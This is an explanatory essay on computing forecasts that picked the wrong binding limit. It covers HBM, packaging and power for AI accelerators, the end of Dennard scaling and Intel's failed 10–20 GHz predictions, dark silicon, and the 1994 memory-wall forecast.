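# How forecasters have misjudged which physical limit holds back computing

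## What it means for a limit to bind

Computing power, the amount of arithmetic that machines can do in a given time, has grown very quickly for more than half a century. Chipmakers, utilities, investors and, lately, governments have to plan around this growth and want to know how long it can go on. Their forecasts depend on which physical limit they think will stop it first. Around 2000 the usual candidates were the heat that chips give off, slow memory and the delay in very thin wires. By the mid-2020s, when companies were buying chips for artificial intelligence by the million, the candidates also included electricity supply and the capacity of a few specialized factories.

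Most of those limits were real, but a real limit may not yet restrict output. Economists call a limit binding when it is the scarcest input at a given time, the only one whose increase would raise total output. Forecasters have often picked a limit that was not binding.

### The hardware

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries up to billions of transistors, which are switches that a voltage turns on or off. Circuits of transistors perform logic and arithmetic. Chipmakers make chips in batches on wafers, thin silicon discs typically 300 millimeters across, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Clock speed is the number of steps that a chip's circuits take in unison each second, measured in gigahertz (billions of steps per second).

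Clock speed alone is a poor guide to how much work a modern chip does, because the chip may perform thousands of operations in each clock cycle. Engineers therefore also measure FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs a chip performs per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition. An AI accelerator is a chip that specializes in the arithmetic of AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, runs at roughly a million billion FLOP/s, and analysts often express the speed of other AI chips as a multiple of it, in H100-equivalents.

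A processor needs data to do arithmetic, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can read from or write to its memory. AI accelerators rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Packaging is the manufacturing step that joins the processor and HBM on one base. AI chips need an advanced form of packaging, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, calls its version CoWoS.

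Interconnect is the wires and links that carry data within a chip, between chips or between data centers. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026) that data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip but at only about one terabyte a second between chips. He gives the example of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which split one model across 160 GPUs. Each transfer of data between those GPUs takes time and electricity.

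Power and energy are easy to confuse. Power is the rate of energy use, which utilities measure in gigawatts, while they measure energy itself in terawatt-hours. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. A grid with plenty of energy over the year may still have no power to spare on a hot afternoon.

### Output as a minimum

Suppose that a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs four tires and one steering wheel. Extra tires are then useless without extra steering wheels. For each input, divide the supply (S) by the amount that one unit of product requires (a). The smallest of the results is the most anyone can make:

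output = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …, Sₙ/aₙ)

The economist Wassily Leontief built this assumption into his models of whole economies. *Resource competition and technological diversity* (Mustafin and Kantarbayeva, 2021) applies it to manufacturing methods generally, on the view that a single method does not allow one input to be swapped for another. Agronomists have an older version, Liebig's law, under which the scarcest nutrient determines the size of the crop.

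Here is an invented example for AI accelerators, covering one year.

| Input | Supply | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (the processor itself) | 20 million pieces | 2 | 10 million |
| HBM | 64 million stacks | 8 | 8 million |
| Packaging | 600,000 wafers | 1/15 of a wafer | 9 million |
| Power | 30 gigawatts | 2,500 watts | 12 million |

Output is 8 million accelerators because there is only enough HBM for that many. More power would not raise output, since a third of the 30 gigawatts is already unused for lack of accelerators. Doubling the HBM supply would provide enough for 16 million accelerators, but output would rise only to 9 million, because packaging then binds. Doubling packaging as well would raise output to 10 million, where logic binds.

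A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that GPUs account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data center, so each chip needs about 2,500 watts once the rest of the building is included. Somebody who used the smaller figure would conclude that 30 gigawatts could run 30 million chips, when it could run only about 12 million.

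To help poor countries choose which reforms to try first, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, gave each obstacle a multiplier, the direct gain from easing it slightly. They advised governments to start with the obstacle that has the largest multiplier. An obstacle that does not bind has a multiplier of zero. In the example, eight more stacks of HBM yield one more accelerator, while extra logic, packaging or power yields none. After the first extra million accelerators, HBM's multiplier drops to zero and packaging's rises above zero. Hausmann and his colleagues also warned against simply attacking the biggest distortion. A country might tax foreign borrowing very heavily, yet gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if few people there want to invest. Easing the most conspicuous shortage in computing can likewise achieve little.

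Forecasters can also mistake the slowest-growing input for the scarcest. A teaching calculator from Stanford labels whichever input is growing slowest as binding. Its default settings have chip production growing at 45% a year, interconnect at 35%, memory bandwidth at 28% and energy capacity at 15%, so the result is energy. But suppose that HBM in the example grows by 28% a year and power by 15%, leaving aside the other inputs. After a year there is HBM for 10.2 million accelerators and power for 13.8 million, so HBM still binds. Power becomes scarcer than HBM only in the fourth year. The calculator's makers call it a "pedagogical toy" and note that its inputs are really coupled, since more chips need more energy.

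Which limit binds also depends on the output one has in mind. Running a finished AI model for users, which engineers call inference, puts different demands on a chip than training the model does. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, treats arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delay as separate limits on how fast and how cheaply a company can run a model. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who counted only FLOP/s would have missed much of the growth in capacity for running agents.

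### Substitution and lead times

Few real recipes are as rigid as the formula. Chip designers who cannot get enough HBM might put six stacks on each accelerator instead of eight. The 64 million stacks are then enough for 10.7 million accelerators, so packaging becomes the binding limit and output is 9 million. Output rises as much as it would if the HBM supply doubled, but each chip is slower on work that depends heavily on memory. This is an example of substitution, which means getting around a scarce input by using more of something else, usually at a higher cost.

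If substitution is possible, the claim that more power adds nothing is also weaker. Owners could use the spare 10 gigawatts to keep old, inefficient accelerators running instead of scrapping them. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage of computing capacity, everyday users would move to cheaper, smaller models, and that AI companies might work harder on running models efficiently. With substitution, a scarcer input raises the cost of computing but does not set a fixed ceiling on it, and the dispute is usually over how steeply that cost rises.

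Firms can change a recipe more easily when they have more time. *Global supply chains amplify economic costs of future extreme heat risk* (2024) uses the minimum formula because a heat wave is short, and firms cannot easily replace a missing input while it lasts. Over several years, the same firms could find other suppliers or change their methods. Forecasters can therefore reasonably treat the recipe as fixed for the next quarter, but they need a good reason to do so for the next decade.

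Lead time, the delay between ordering an input and being able to use it, has the opposite effect and keeps a limit in place even when everyone is willing to pay. Patel says a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data center less than one, and that Amazon has built some data centers in eight months. Suppose that in the invented example buyers order more of everything in January, and that new packaging lines take one year while new HBM factories take three. Packaging capacity grows in the second year, but output stays at 8 million because HBM still limits it. The input with the longest lead time can go on binding after the supply of the others has grown, even if it did not look like the scarcest at the start.

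Suppliers' caution makes the delay longer, because work on a new factory starts only when somebody believes the forecast. Chip-equipment and memory companies are wary after past busts, and according to Patel they tend to build less than their customers ask for until the demand is beyond doubt.

### Three errors

Forecasters can misread a table like the one above in three ways, and telling them apart matters because they call for different corrections.

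A forecaster can name the wrong limit. For example, a forecaster sees data centers struggling to get electricity and concludes that power will hold down output, when the actual limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A company that acts on this forecast by building another 10 gigawatts wastes money, because it gets no additional accelerators. The mistake is hard to spot from the output figure alone, since a forecast of 8 million accelerators could come true because of an HBM shortage the forecaster never considered.

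Another error is naming the right limit but the wrong date. With the growth rates from the Stanford calculator, power overtakes HBM as the scarcer input in the fourth year. Someone who predicts it for next year is right about the trend but has misjudged how much slack there was at the start. Forecasters whose predicted limit has not appeared can excuse themselves by saying it is still coming, and sometimes they are right. A forecast therefore deserves credit for naming the right limit only if it gave a date or at least a range.

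The remaining error is treating a real limit as fixed. The forecaster correctly identifies HBM as the limit and puts this year's ceiling at 8 million, but then assumes the ceiling will stay there through 2030. But high prices pay for new factories, and engineers find ways to use less HBM. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel (no relation), complained of hearing for years that the industry was "bottlenecked by this specific thing, therefore AI compute can't scale more than X".

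The complaint is fair, but it doesn't follow that a way around a limit will always turn up in time, because some limits ease too slowly to help. EUV tools, the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, come from one Dutch company, ASML. It can make about 70 a year, and Dylan Patel expects little more than 100 a year by 2030 even if its suppliers expand aggressively.

### Three tests

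Computing forecasters have to tell, without hindsight, which limit is binding, and development economists have faced the same problem with whole countries. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) gives ways to check whether a shortage of skills is holding an economy back. Santos and Hani argue that an input binds only if it is scarcer than the inputs that go with it, so a shortage alone is weak evidence. Their methods carry over to computing with few changes.

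If an input holds everyone back, buyers should be bidding up its price or lining up for it. Santos and Hani caution that regulated or subsidized prices can hide scarcity, and electricity is an example. In Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), the wholesale cost of running one clothes-dryer load ranges from below zero to $20, while an American household on the average rate pays 64 cents regardless. The queue to connect to the grid is more informative. The median wait for a new US power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023.

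Queues overstate demand, though, because some connection requests are speculative or duplicates. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000. A power shortage also may not cause blackouts. Utilities generally refuse to connect customers they cannot serve reliably, Fortune (2026) reported, so a data center may instead wait years or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt. Prices can also stay low during a shortage because a seller chooses not to raise them much. Patel says that ASML, which has no competitor, has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved.

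Paying to get around a limit is also evidence that the limit binds. When xAI's data center in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, and the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site. Grid power is cheaper on average, so the company was paying for speed. That shows that the grid connection was holding up this project and that the limit could be moved.

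Idle inputs are a second kind of evidence, because when one input binds, the others pile up. Chips sitting in warehouses for want of electricity suggest that power is the limit, and finished, powered halls with no chips in them suggest that the chip supply is. The test needs care with anything that engineers size for peak demand. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused for half the time, but that doesn't show whether any was spare at the busiest hour. The test can also miss a shortage that buyers see coming, because they cut their other orders to match it and nothing piles up.

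Analysts can reach different verdicts from the same evidence if they have different outputs in mind. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the binding constraint on computing capacity, citing waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia and developers who care more about speed than price. Epoch AI called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) perhaps the most binding constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Both could be right, since the first claim is about machines in operation and the second is about chips leaving the factory.

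The strongest test of whether a limit was binding is whether output jumped when somebody eased it. If output hardly moved, something else was holding it back. Santos and Hani compare Ghana with Thailand. Ghana greatly expanded schooling after 1970 but its income per head stagnated, while Thailand expanded schooling less and its income boomed. Years in school were evidently not what held Ghana back. A lack of skills still could have been, because many pupils in poor countries learned little in school. Computing has a similar problem when a new factory opens on schedule but few of its chips work.

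AI chips have already gone through one such test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that TSMC expanded packaging in 2025 and HBM became the bottleneck. Somebody has to spend the money before anyone learns the result, so a forecaster writing beforehand can use only prices, queues, idle stock and what happened the last time a limit was relaxed.

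## Clock speeds and the end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, chipmakers could make processors faster by shrinking their transistors, in principle without making the chips run hotter. Around 2000, Intel, the dominant processor maker, expected smaller transistors to bring clock speeds of 10 or even 20 gigahertz within the decade. Its desktop processors stalled just below 4 gigahertz in 2004 because of heat, which engineers inside Intel had identified as the limit years earlier.

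### Dennard's rules

A transistor's gate, which turns it on and off, is an electrode on a thin layer of insulation above the silicon. A voltage on the gate lets current flow through the silicon underneath, and that current charges the gates of the next transistors in the circuit. Each time a gate charges and discharges, the circuit turns C × V² of energy into heat, where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge that the gate and its wiring hold per volt.

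Power density is the heat a chip produces per unit of area. If every transistor switches once per clock step, it equals that energy times the number of transistors in the area (N) and the clock speed (f):

power density = N × C × V² × f

In a real chip only some transistors switch at each step, which lowers the total but does not change how it scales.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the derivation. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area, so k² times as many fit. The smaller gate holds less charge per volt, but its thinner insulation partly offsets this, so its capacitance, C, falls to 1/k. The charge each transistor moves, C × V, therefore falls by a factor of k², while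 its current falls only by a factor of k. The transistor switches k times faster, and the clock can speed up to match. V², the last term in the power formula, falls to 1/k².

A typical value of k is 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of transistors in each generation of chips.

| Quantity | Rule | k = 1.4 | k = 1.4, voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area (N) | k² | 1.96 | 1.96 |
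| Capacitance (C) | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock speed (f) | k | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Voltage squared (V²) | 1/k² | 0.51 | 1 |
| **Power density** | **1** | **1** | **1.96** |

Under Dennard scaling, voltage falls with each generation, which lets a chip with twice the transistors run 40% faster and give off the same heat as its predecessor. If the voltage stays constant, power density doubles each generation and is more than seven times as high after three. If designers also hold the clock speed constant, power density still rises by a factor of 1.4 each generation, as long as all the transistors are in use.

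Chipmakers never followed Dennard's rules exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s so that chips would work with the rest of the computer. Clock speeds also rose faster than the rules allowed. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) found that the clock speeds of Intel's processors had doubled each generation, when scaling theory implied a gain of 43%. Designers got the rest largely by dividing the work into shorter steps, so that less had to be done in each clock cycle. *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (Kogge, 2011), a lecture course, estimates that voltage fell by a factor of about k^0.7 per generation before 2004 and only k^0.2 afterwards, where k is the factor by which transistor dimensions shrink. With k at 1.4, power density rises 22% a generation on the earlier trend and 71% on the later one if clock speeds keep rising.

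### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. Borkar estimated that in a chip at 100°C, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten.

Dennard's rules require the threshold voltage to fall along with the supply voltage. Borkar started from a threshold of 450 millivolts and lowered it by 15% a generation. The chip's leakage power then rose about fivefold each generation, while its switching power stayed constant. At that rate, leakage that begins at 1% of switching power exceeds it after three generations.

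Engineers could instead lower the supply voltage and leave the threshold voltage alone, but the current through a transistor is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the two. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 narrows the gap from 0.7 volts to 0.4, and the transistor loses about two-thirds of its current. It uses less energy but switches much more slowly, so the change doesn't help if the aim is a faster clock.

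The gate insulation also reached a limit. It has to get thinner as the transistor shrinks, and by June 2001 Intel (2001) had built experimental transistors with insulation three atomic layers thick. Electrons can cross a layer that thin even when the transistor is off. That November, Intel (2001) reported that leakage through the insulation was becoming one of the largest sources of chip power consumption. It announced a replacement material that cut this leakage more than 10,000-fold, and expected to start using parts of the new design as early as 2005.

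Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013) point out in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* that Dennard's theory left out both kinds of leakage, neither of which mattered in 1974. They date the end of Dennard scaling to the 90-nanometer generation of chips, which reached Intel's desktop processors in 2004. Two generations later, Intel (2007) put new insulating and gate materials into its 45-nanometer transistors. These materials let transistors keep shrinking, but the threshold problem remained, so the supply voltage hardly changed.

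By 2007, the chip industry had lowered its expectations of how far voltage would fall. The *Executive Summary* (2007) of its shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), projects that the supply voltage of fast chips will fall from 1.1 volts in 2007 to 0.65 in 2022, while the gate shrinks from 25 nanometers to 4.5. Under Dennard's rule, the voltage would have fallen to 0.2 volts.

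### The forecasts of 10 and 20 gigahertz

Intel launched the Pentium 4 in late 2000 at up to 1.5 gigahertz. Its design split each instruction's work into 20 short stages, twice as many as its predecessor, so that the clock could run faster. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*, a hardware review from December 2000, said the design could realistically reach 8 to 10 gigahertz within five years, at an estimated 0.85 volts. In August 2001, Intel executive vice president Paul Otellini said the design should reach 10 gigahertz in its lifetime (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*).

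Intel's researchers were bolder, predicting in June 2001 that processors would approach 20 gigahertz, at less than one volt, in about 2007. In December, Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001) reported a forecast of 20 to 25 gigahertz by the same year. The researchers were extrapolating from existing individual transistors that could switch a trillion times a second. The following February, Markoff (2002), in *The Increase in Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, reported that Intel had run a portion of a processor at up to 10 gigahertz. A small circuit can reach that speed because it produces little heat in total, so the result was weak evidence that a whole chip could.

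Forecasters outside Intel made similar predictions. A textbook chapter, *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 gigahertz, predicted 10 gigahertz within five years. The roadmap's committees, with members from companies and research labs across the industry, expected 10 gigahertz later than Intel did but forecast much higher speeds for later years. Kahng (2002) reproduces the 2001 edition's clock table, and Kogge's updated slides give figures from the 2013 edition.

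| Year | 2001 roadmap | 2007 roadmap | 2013 roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz | |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 7.3 GHz | |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.2 GHz | |
| 2022 | | 14.3 GHz | 5.8 GHz |

A note in the 2007 edition explains the change. In the 2005 edition, the committees had projected that clock speed would grow as fast as transistor speed, about 17% a year. In 2007 they still expected transistors to speed up at that rate, but they cut the projected growth in clock speed to 8%, partly because clocks had already slowed and partly to keep a chip within 200 watts. At the old rate, 4.7 gigahertz in 2007 would have become about 51 in 2022. Even the revised forecast of 14.3 gigahertz was far too high, since the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts on one or two cores.

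The roadmap's errors deserve some leniency because its figures are partly targets for suppliers. The computer architect Hadi Esmaeilzadeh told MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, that the consortium sets targets for the industry. An earlier edition was also accurate for a while. According to Design & Reuse, the 1999 roadmap projected clock speeds of 2.1 gigahertz in 2001, which chipmakers were reaching at the time, and 3.5 gigahertz in 2004, which was about right. Its next projection, 4.15 gigahertz in 2005, was wrong.

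### The warnings from inside Intel

Borkar, who directed Intel's Circuit Research Laboratory, published his article more than a year before the Pentium 4 went on sale. He assumed that with each generation clock speeds would keep doubling, chips would keep growing by 25% and voltage would fall by 30%. On those trends, a processor's power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 in 2010, or to roughly 10,000 if the voltage did not fall. He pointed out that chips already produced more heat per unit of area than a kitchen hot plate.

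Borkar correctly expected power delivery and heat to become the main limits on performance. He proposed limiting chip size, to keep power between 100 and 200 watts, and continuing to lower the voltage. But the calculation in the same article showed that lower voltage would increase leakage, and within a few years leakage was too high for voltage to keep falling.

Patrick Gelsinger, also of Intel, gave a similar warning at the industry's main circuit conference in February 2001. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) projected the power of future processors from existing trends and called the results "prohibitively large for any practical application". He argued that the industry could not continue as before and listed alternatives, including several processors on one chip and special-purpose circuits, both of which were later adopted. Yet he also predicted that the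 processor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 gigahertz.

Gelsinger's paper suggests that the people who saw the problem kept the forecast partly because they were wary of being too cautious about clock speed again. In 1989 Intel had predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4 had 42 million and started at 1.5 gigahertz. The forecast was about right on transistors but several times too low on speed, and Gelsinger concluded that Intel had underestimated what engineers could do.

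Intel also expected better transistors to solve the heat problem on schedule, and it did not change its clock forecast. When it announced the new insulation in November 2001, Gerald Marcyk, who ran its components research, said that "Power and heat are the biggest issues for this decade". His goal was a chip with 25 times the transistors at ten times the speed and no increase in power.

Simple arithmetic, which anyone could have done at the time, undermined that confidence. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* lists Intel's claims for its 10-gigahertz chips, including that they would use significantly less power than then-current processors because they would run at 1 volt or less. The Pentium 4 ran at 1.7 volts and used 0.18-micron technology, and the new chips would use 0.07-micron technology. By the power formula, an unchanged Pentium 4 design, shrunk and run at 10 gigahertz and 1 volt, would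 use about 90% as much power as before. But the same list gave the new chip 400 million transistors. If the extra transistors were all busy logic, the chip would use more than eight times as much power as the Pentium 4. Gelsinger put the power of on-chip memory at about a tenth of that of logic, so if the extra transistors were all memory, power would still rise by about two-thirds. These estimates also leave out leakage and assume that the voltage would fall.

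Lead time also mattered. The Pentium 4, on sale by 2001, needed high clock speeds to perform well, so changing direction meant designing a different processor. Intel had also taught its customers to compare computers by gigahertz, so a chip with a lower clock speed would have been hard to sell even if it was better.

### The move to many cores

Intel released the 90-nanometer Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, in early 2004. Under Dennard scaling, a shrunken chip should have needed less power, but The Register (2004) reported in May that Prescott drew more than its 130-nanometer predecessor. Intel's new laptop chip, by contrast, drew less power than the one it replaced, despite having nearly twice as many transistors. It also performed about as well as a Pentium 4 while running at a much lower clock speed.

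Intel cancelled the Pentium 4's successor, Tejas, that same month, along with a related server chip, and brought forward chips with two cores, each a complete processor, on one piece of silicon. Bill Kircos, an Intel spokesman, told eWeek that faster progress on dual-core chips had made Tejas unnecessary. He denied any engineering difficulty, although IT World Canada cited reports that the cancelled chips used even more power than Prescott. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* quoted an analyst who asked whether multicore had begun to look better or the old approach worse. Prescott's record suggests the latter. In October Intel also dropped its plan for a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and The Register (2004) reported that the company would add on-chip memory to the existing design instead.

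Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core on about the same power, because a core's power scales with its clock speed and the square of its voltage. Lowering both clock and voltage by 20% cuts a core's power to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51% of the original. Two such cores therefore use about as much power as the original core and can do 1.6 times the work. Gelsinger had made a related argument from chip area. In Intel's experience, doubling the area of a single core made it only about 1.4 times faster, while two cores of the original size came close to doubling throughput on suitable work.

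Both calculations assume that the software can split its work between cores. Amdahl's law gives the cost when it cannot. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, the speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a program's work can run in parallel, 64 cores run it less than nine times faster than one core, and no number of cores can run it more than ten times faster. Chipmakers had added cores instead of raising clock speeds. Such substitutions usually take more effort, and in this case much of it fell to programmers.

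### Transistor counts after 2004

Some observers mistook the stall in clock speeds for the end of Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Slides by Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carried the heading "Moore's Law in Trouble" above a chart of processor speed. In February 2026 a reader of The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* still dated the end of the law to 2005, and the blog's author replied that 2005 was instead when single processors stopped getting faster.

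Transistor counts and density kept rising through those years. Intel's timeline lists 42 million transistors in the Pentium 4 of 2000 and 291 million in its dual-core chips of 2005 and 2006. Its four-core processor of January 2007 had more than 580 million, according to an Intel background paper. Memory cells, a good test of density because every chipmaker builds them, shrank from 2.45 square microns in 2000 to 0.346 in January 2006, according to Intel's figures.

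Transistor counts kept growing long after that, though growth became harder. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, about 1,900 times as many as the first Pentium 4, or a doubling every two years. Part of that increase comes from the H100's chip being nearly four times as large. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, a paper on the models behind the roadmap, describes a "scaling gap" since 2008, in which density no longer doubles with each generation. Moore's law slowed some years after Dennard scaling ended, for different reasons, including the difficulty of printing such fine patterns.

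### Dark silicon

If the number of transistors on a chip keeps growing while the power each one uses falls too slowly, the chip may not be able to run them all at once. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how much of a future chip would have to stay switched off and how much faster more cores could still make it.

They began with two sets of assumptions about transistors, one from the 2010 roadmap and a more cautious one based on predictions by Borkar. Between the 45-nanometer and 8-nanometer generations, the roadmap had clock speed rising 3.85-fold and the power of a given core falling to 12%. The cautious version had clock speed rising by only 34% and power falling to 22%. Next they collected data on 152 real processors and used the best 45-nanometer designs to estimate the least area and power that a core of any given speed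 needs. Finally they filled a chip with cores until it ran out of room or power:

number of cores = min(chip area / area per core, power budget / power per core)

"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" fixed the area for cores at 111 square millimeters and the power at 125 watts, the figures for a four-core Intel processor of 2008. It then searched for the best chip for each of 12 test programs, accounting for memory speed and how much of each program could run in parallel.

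The paper illustrates the power limit with a core from an Intel laptop chip. On the roadmap's assumptions, the core would shrink to 0.71 square millimeters at 8 nanometers and use 1.88 watts. There would be room for 156 such cores but power for only 67, so 57% of the area would be dark.

Across the test programs, Esmaeilzadeh and his colleagues expected 21% of the chip to be powered off at 22 nanometers and more than half at 8. They projected an average speed-up of 7.9 times by 2024 on the roadmap's assumptions, and 3.7 times on more cautious ones, which put 8 nanometers in 2018. Doubling performance every generation would have given 32 times. They warned that developing new transistors could become unprofitable in as few as three to five years because chips would not be able to use them.

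The abstract attributes the limit to power, but in the model a lack of parallelism held back most of the programs at least as much. When the researchers raised the power budget from 125 watts to 500, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than ten times faster, because too little of their work could run in parallel. Only four had enough parallelism to keep up with doubling even in theory. Even with 99% of the work parallel, most programs gained only about 15-fold within 125 watts.

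Testing the 7.9 figure directly would require running the same programs on a chip with the same area and power, but core counts allow a rough check. In the model, the best number of conventional cores was fewer than 64. AMD's EPYC 9965, a server processor from 2024, has 192 cores and can draw 500 watts. The same ratio gives 48 cores at the model's assumed budget of 125 watts, so the estimate holds up well at that power. Power budgets then rose because server owners were willing to pay for more electricity and cooling.

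Chips with half their area switched off never became normal, and the researchers had not expected them to. In the 2013 version of the paper, they said smaller chips were more likely. Designers also run cores more slowly when many are busy, so that the cores can share the available power. The EPYC 9965 can run a few cores at 3.7 gigahertz, but its guaranteed speed with all of them busy is 2.25 gigahertz. Phone chips include separate circuits for video, photographs and AI, many of which sit idle at any moment. Power still limits these chips, but it leads to slower clocks and idle special-purpose circuits more than to switched-off cores.

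AI accelerators are much further from the forecast. The table compares the H100 with Intel's Core i7-965, the fastest of the 2008 processors the model is based on.

| | Core i7-965 (2008) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 731 million | 80 billion |
| Chip area | 263 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Maximum clock speed | about 3.5 GHz | about 2 GHz |
| Power | 130 W | 700 W |
| Peak 32-bit arithmetic | 0.1 trillion FLOP/s | 67 trillion FLOP/s |

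The H100 does about 650 times as much arithmetic at its peak, and about 120 times as much per watt. Some of the gain comes from a larger chip and a bigger power budget, but most comes from using the transistors differently. A conventional core uses much of its energy to fetch instructions, predict what the program will do next and move data around, while an accelerator uses a much larger share for arithmetic. Peak figures overstate the H100's performance, since in practice it often waits for memory, but the gap is too large for that to account for it.

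Critics of the 2011 paper usually object that it assumed general-purpose cores, and its own results support them. The researchers modeled GPU-like chips too, but on programs chosen for ordinary processors, and their average speed-up was only 2.7 times. When the researchers tried ray tracing, a graphics task that splits almost perfectly across cores, the best chip at 8 nanometers had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which splits just as readily. The forecast was reasonable for the programs it covered but failed for computing in general, because the work that came to matter most resembled ray tracing.

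Within months, *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) disputed that designers would have to leave cores dark. Esmaeilzadeh told MIRI that some people in industry and academia had found the conclusions too pessimistic, while device physicists he spoke to confirmed that the problem with transistors was dire. He had always said that the numbers would hold only without a breakthrough in manufacturing or chip design. Asked for ways out, he named specialized accelerators, such as GPUs, and computing that tolerates small errors to save energy. AI chips now combine the two, as accelerators that do much of their arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which would be too imprecise for most scientific work.

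## The memory wall, from 1994 to AI chips

A faster processor does more work only if data reaches it in time. In December 1994, ten years before Intel's clock speeds stalled, University of Virginia computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted that processors would soon spend so long waiting for memory that making them faster would not speed up programs. They called this point the memory wall. Most programs did not reach it when Wulf and McKee expected, but it is now one of the main limits on running AI models.

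### The forecast

Computers keep most of their data in DRAM, a cheap type of memory on separate chips. A processor takes much longer to fetch data from DRAM than to do arithmetic on it. Designers therefore add a cache, a small and much faster memory on the processor itself, which holds copies of recently used data. A program continues almost at once if the data it needs is in the cache (a hit), but has to wait for DRAM if it isn't (a miss).

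Let p be the share of memory accesses that hit the cache, t_c the time a hit takes and t_m the time DRAM takes. The average access then takes

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, put numbers into this formula. They assumed that a hit takes one clock cycle and a miss takes four, and that the cache is perfect, meaning it never drops data the program will need again. Even a perfect cache misses the first time a program uses a piece of data, and they assumed that these "compulsory" misses make up 1% of accesses.

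In "Hitting the Memory Wall", Wulf and McKee assumed that processors were getting 80% faster each year and DRAM only 7%. A DRAM access would therefore take 1.68 times as many processor cycles each year as the year before (1.80 ÷ 1.07).

| Year | Cycles for a DRAM access | Cycles for an average access |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | 730 | 8.3 |
| 2010 | 9,800 | 99 |

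In most programs, at least one instruction in five uses memory. At one instruction per cycle, the processor has about five cycles of work for each access. Once the average access takes longer than that, memory alone determines how long the program takes, and a faster processor doesn't help. Wulf and McKee concluded that this point was less than a decade away, and their formula puts it at about the start of 2004.

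They tried other assumptions too, and the date did not move very far. Their formula gives these years for the wall, with DRAM improving by 7% a year throughout:

| Yearly processor improvement | 90% of accesses hit | 99% hit | 99.8% hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2002 | 2009 | 2013 |
| 80% | 1999 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 100% | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |

With processors improving by 80% a year, cutting the cache miss rate fivefold, from 1% to 0.2%, delays the wall by only three years, because the gap between processor and memory speeds also grows fivefold in that time. Other researchers repeated the calculation with their own figures for caches and growth rates. They reached much the same conclusion with different dates, according to slides from Hot Chips, an annual conference of chip designers.

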